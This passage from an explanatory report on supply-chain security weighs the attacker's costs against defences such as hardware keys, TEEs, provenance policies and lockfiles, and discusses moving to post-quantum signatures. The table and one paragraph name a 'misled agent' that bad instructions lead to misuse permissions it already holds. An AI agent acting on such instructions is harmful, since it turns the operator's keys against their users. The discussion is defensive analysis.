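| Misled agent | Dearer for installations: the package needs an approved signer | Dearer for installations: the package needs an approved source | Dearer: the agent can misuse the key but not reveal it | Unaffected: the approved software is still running | Unaffected: approved code follows the bad instructions |

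An attacker will usually choose the cheapest attack that works, so the cost of getting past a set of defences is the lowest cost among the attacks that remain:

cost to the attacker = min(C₁, C₂, C₃, ...)

For example, a publisher might move its signing key into a hardware keystore and raise the cost of copying it from $5,000 to $50,000. If users' installers don't check signatures and an upload token is still in a settings file, the attacker can use the token and pay nothing extra.

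A defence can make an attack only slightly harder. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October already controlled every repository, and could have satisfied a provenance policy that compared source repositories by putting the malware in the official repository instead of a lookalike. That would have taken a few more minutes and left the code where a maintainer might notice it. The policy added no work for the TanStack attacker, an outsider who had only the use of a shared cache, because the provenance record was already correct.

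Measured boot and TEEs protect better against a malicious release if the operator extends measurement to packages, as Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture and the Omega system can. Services then refuse an agent that has installed the release, unless someone has approved the release's hash.

None of the five defences stops a misled agent from misusing permissions it already has. Sambrook and Sovio's registered hash can prevent the misuse of signing permissions if the operator knows in advance what the agent should sign.

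### What defenders pay

Hardware is often the smallest expense, since most modern PCs already contain a TPM and DigiCert's $699 certificate works with a hardware token. Staff time costs more. After the March attack, LiteLLM paused all releases while it reviewed its supply chain, then resumed with version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff describe splitting that pipeline into four isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. The review and rebuild made the March attack harder to repeat but did not stop the October attacker, who controlled the pipeline itself.

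A company can also weaken its own rules to avoid delays, as LiteLLM did when it relaxed its approval process to publish fixes more often. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the lowest two of their five security levels to cause little disruption, the third to constrain work noticeably, and the top two to change how an organization operates, for example by restricting researchers' travel and communication.

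False alarms take up time too. In Santos-Grueiro's test, pnpm's setting against weaker evidence blocked 76 of 997 recently updated packages. At that rate, a company that makes 1,000 package updates a year would get about 76 alarms. If each took 20 minutes to review, the reviews would take about 25 hours a year, which is easily manageable. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has approved 75 harmless releases will also approve the malicious one.

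Defenders who use TEEs also have to wait for chip and server makers to fix flaws, and those who rely on certificates need the certificate authority to revoke bad ones, which it sometimes cannot do. Zhao and colleagues describe "ghost certificates", which an authority has trouble revoking because the separate certificates it uses to sign revocation notices are no longer valid. They also found 315 cases in which malware evaded revocation because its makers held several certificates under the same or slightly altered names.

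### If attackers could forge signatures

Every comparison so far assumes that an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed and affect even programs that use the algorithms correctly. The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

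The statement on OpenAI's and Anthropic's nonpublic cryptography research does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government have said whether the findings break any algorithm or only weaken it. An operator therefore can't work out what resources an attacker would need to forge a signature today.

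Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Those are the two main families of signatures in use, and the elliptic-curve family includes the ECDSA signatures on AMD's and Intel's attestation quotes. Prince's advice is a precaution and does not establish that either family is broken.

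A hardware keystore would give no protection against an attacker who could calculate a private key from its public key, because the attacker would not need access to the keystore. The attacker could sign releases as a publisher, log in as an agent, or forge quotes from machines that do not exist. In the cost model, F would include the cost of calculating one key, so the attacker would start with a key that many people trust. A certificate authority's or chip maker's key could be worth far more than one agent's key, even if both cost the same to calculate.

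Hash functions might still be secure, and if so, an installer can check packages against the hashes in a lockfile without signatures. The companies did not say that hash functions are safe, but the post-quantum standards they recommend also rely on them, which suggests that the weaknesses are elsewhere. A lockfile cannot help with a new release, because the user must first get its hash from someone trustworthy.

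### Moving to post-quantum signatures

One kind of post-quantum signature relies only on a hash function. In its simplest form, to sign a single bit, a publisher chooses two random secrets, a and b, and publishes H(a) and H(b). The publisher then reveals a to sign a 0, or b to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare it with the published value. To forge a signature on the other bit, an attacker would have to find an input that hashes to the other published value.

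Signing the 256-bit hash of a release this way takes 256 pairs of secrets, and the publisher can safely use the key only once. If each secret is 32 bytes long, the signature is 256 × 32 = 8,192 bytes. NIST's SLH-DSA standard combines many small keys so that one public key can verify many signatures. Its shortest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Another NIST standard, ML-DSA, uses mathematical structures called lattices, and its signatures are at least 2,420 bytes. The extra bytes hardly matter for a package of several megabytes, but they would noticeably increase the traffic of an agent that signs every web request.

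Anthropic has also published papers on lattices. According to the joint statement, these papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Johnson reports that one of them describes theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, but that the weaknesses are not serious enough for people to stop using the algorithms. A publisher worried about lattices could choose SLH-DSA, though its signatures are longer.

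On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to replace algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them.

The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Signatures do not have that problem, because a forgery is useful only if someone accepts it after the algorithm fails. But an attacker who could forge signed timestamps could backdate new malware, so publishers need to re-sign their old releases or give users a trusted list of hashes before that becomes possible.

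A chip that permanently records a key cannot accept a new one, as MSI found when its Boot Guard keys leaked. A software update also cannot add a new signature algorithm if the circuits or permanent code that check signatures support only older ones. A software publisher, by contrast, can send users a new public key and a program that supports the new algorithm.

Even a chip that accepts updates has to check them with its old algorithm. Its maker needs to deliver the new algorithm before attackers can forge signatures, because after that the chip could not tell the maker's update from an attacker's. A verifier trusts an attestation key only because the manufacturer certified it, so a new key made on a machine already in use needs a new certificate. The chip cannot safely prove that the new key is genuine by signing the certificate request with its old key once attackers can calculate it. Some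 owners may have to replace the hardware.
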